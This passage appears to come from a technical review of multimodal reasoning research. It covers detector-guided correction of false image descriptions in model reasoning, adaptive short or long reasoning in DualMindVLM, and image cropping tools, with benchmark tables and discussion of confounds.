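Correcting a model's reasoning as it writes tests a different claim, that false statements in the reasoning lead to wrong answers. Uppaal and colleagues did this without any training. A detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first perception step that misdescribes the image. The model is then told to rewrite that step based on the image and gets up to three attempts. It continues from the corrected text, and the detector checks the new steps.

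The table shows the Unfaithful Perception Rate (the share of perception steps that misdescribe the image) and the accuracy of the final answers, before and after this procedure.

| Model | Test | Unfaithful Perception Rate (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
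| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |

The fall in the error rate follows partly from the method, which rewrites steps until they pass the detector, a Claude model. The judge that measured the error rate, Claude Sonnet 4, produces labels that agree almost perfectly with the detector's, so the rewritten steps will naturally tend to pass the judge as well.

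ThinkLite-VL's rate on MMVP still fell to 2.1% when the detector was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from a different developer, so the reduction isn't just due to two Claude models agreeing. But answer accuracy dropped to 32.0%, below the original 35.0%.

The two detectors left almost the same share of false steps, but accuracy differed by 23 questions out of 300, so accuracy must depend on more than the number of false steps. Qwen may have missed the errors that affected the answer, or prompted the model to replace specific statements with vague ones, which are rarely false but may not help answer the question.

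The gains with Claude still suggest that false reasoning steps cause some wrong answers. The clearest gain is on HallusionBench, where accuracy rose by nine points on about 1,000 questions. On MMVP, a three-point change is only nine questions, so OpenVLThinker's loss there may be due to chance.

The gains may also come from information about the image in the detector's feedback. If a model writes that a door is open and the detector marks this as wrong, the model can infer that the door is closed without looking again. When ThinkLite-VL acted as its own detector, the error rate fell only to 6.5% and accuracy dropped to 33.3%, so the model evidently needed outside help to find its mistakes.

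The rewriting attempts also give a rough idea of which errors come from poor use of the image and which from an inability to read it. Of 5,532 steps that the detector flagged, the model corrected 2,096 on the first attempt and another 1,219 on the second or third. The remaining 40% were still wrong. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the visual knowledge to fix these. If so, reminding it to look at the image would not help. The true share of such errors may be higher than 40%, because some of the successful corrections could be guesses.

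### Reasoning briefly when that is enough

If length itself causes errors, a model that writes less on simple questions should make fewer errors. Lin and colleagues trained such a model, DualMindVLM, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They sampled several responses to each training question from the base model, then labeled the question "Short Thinking:" if the responses averaged under 100 tokens and "Long Thinking:" if they averaged above 200.

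In the GRPO stage, half of the responses to each question began with the assigned label, and the model generated the beginning of the others itself. Training rewarded correct answers and use of the right label. The trained model sets the length of its responses, but a user can also set it by supplying the label.

The table shows accuracy and average response length on two general visual benchmarks.

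| Model | MMStar accuracy (%) | MMStar tokens | MMBench accuracy (%) | MMBench tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 63.9 | 155 | 83.0 | 73 |
| ThinkLite | 65.0 | 175 | 88.7 | 113 |
| VL-Rethinker | 64.9 | 231 | 87.6 | 201 |
| DualMindVLM | 65.3 | 121 | 88.3 | 69 |

DualMindVLM matches the accuracy of the other trained models with much shorter responses. This is a good reason to avoid unnecessary reasoning, since shorter responses take less computation. But VL-Rethinker's responses were two to three times as long and not much less accurate, so length alone doesn't seem to do much harm in this range. The models had different training data, which could hide a small effect of length.

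These are accuracy scores, and the longer responses may still contain more false statements about the image. DualMindVLM would be well suited to testing this because its response length can be changed without changing its weights. Researchers could give it the same questions with each label and grade the perception steps. But the labels also change the kind of reasoning, so the comparison wouldn't completely isolate the effect of length.

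### Cropping and zooming

Some models can call image tools while they reason, for example to crop and enlarge part of the picture. The software then adds the result to the model's input as a new image. Enlarging small details gives them more tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, a label 56 pixels square takes up four image tokens, but 64 when enlarged to 224 pixels square.

Wang and colleagues compared two 7B models of this kind, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, with the Qwen2.5-VL-7B base model.

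| Model | V* | HRBench | InfoVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 71.4 | 69.2 | 80.7 | 54.3 | 68.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.3 | 72.8 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 65.3 |
| DeepEyes | 88.9 | 73.1 | 87.7 | 45.2 | 64.9 |

Both models do much better than the base model on perception, especially at finding small details, and worse on reasoning. So reinforcement learning doesn't inherently favour reasoning over perception. But these are finished models with different training data, so their lower scores on MMMU and MathVista may have little to do with the tools.

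The perception gains don't identify a cause either, because a crop changes several things at once. It shows the model part of the image again, which would help if the errors came from forgetting. It also removes distracting surroundings, which would help if the errors came from scattered attention, and provides more detail, which would help if the vision encoder was limited. Returning the same crop without enlarging it, or returning an enlarged crop of an irrelevant area, would help separate these causes.

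MoCA's results suggest that much of the gain doesn't require tools. After training on data that included Pixel Reasoner's visual questions, it scored 86.6 on V* without tools, between the scores of the two tool-using models. Even the version trained with only an outcome reward reached 79.7, a gain over the base model nearly half as large as DeepEyes's.
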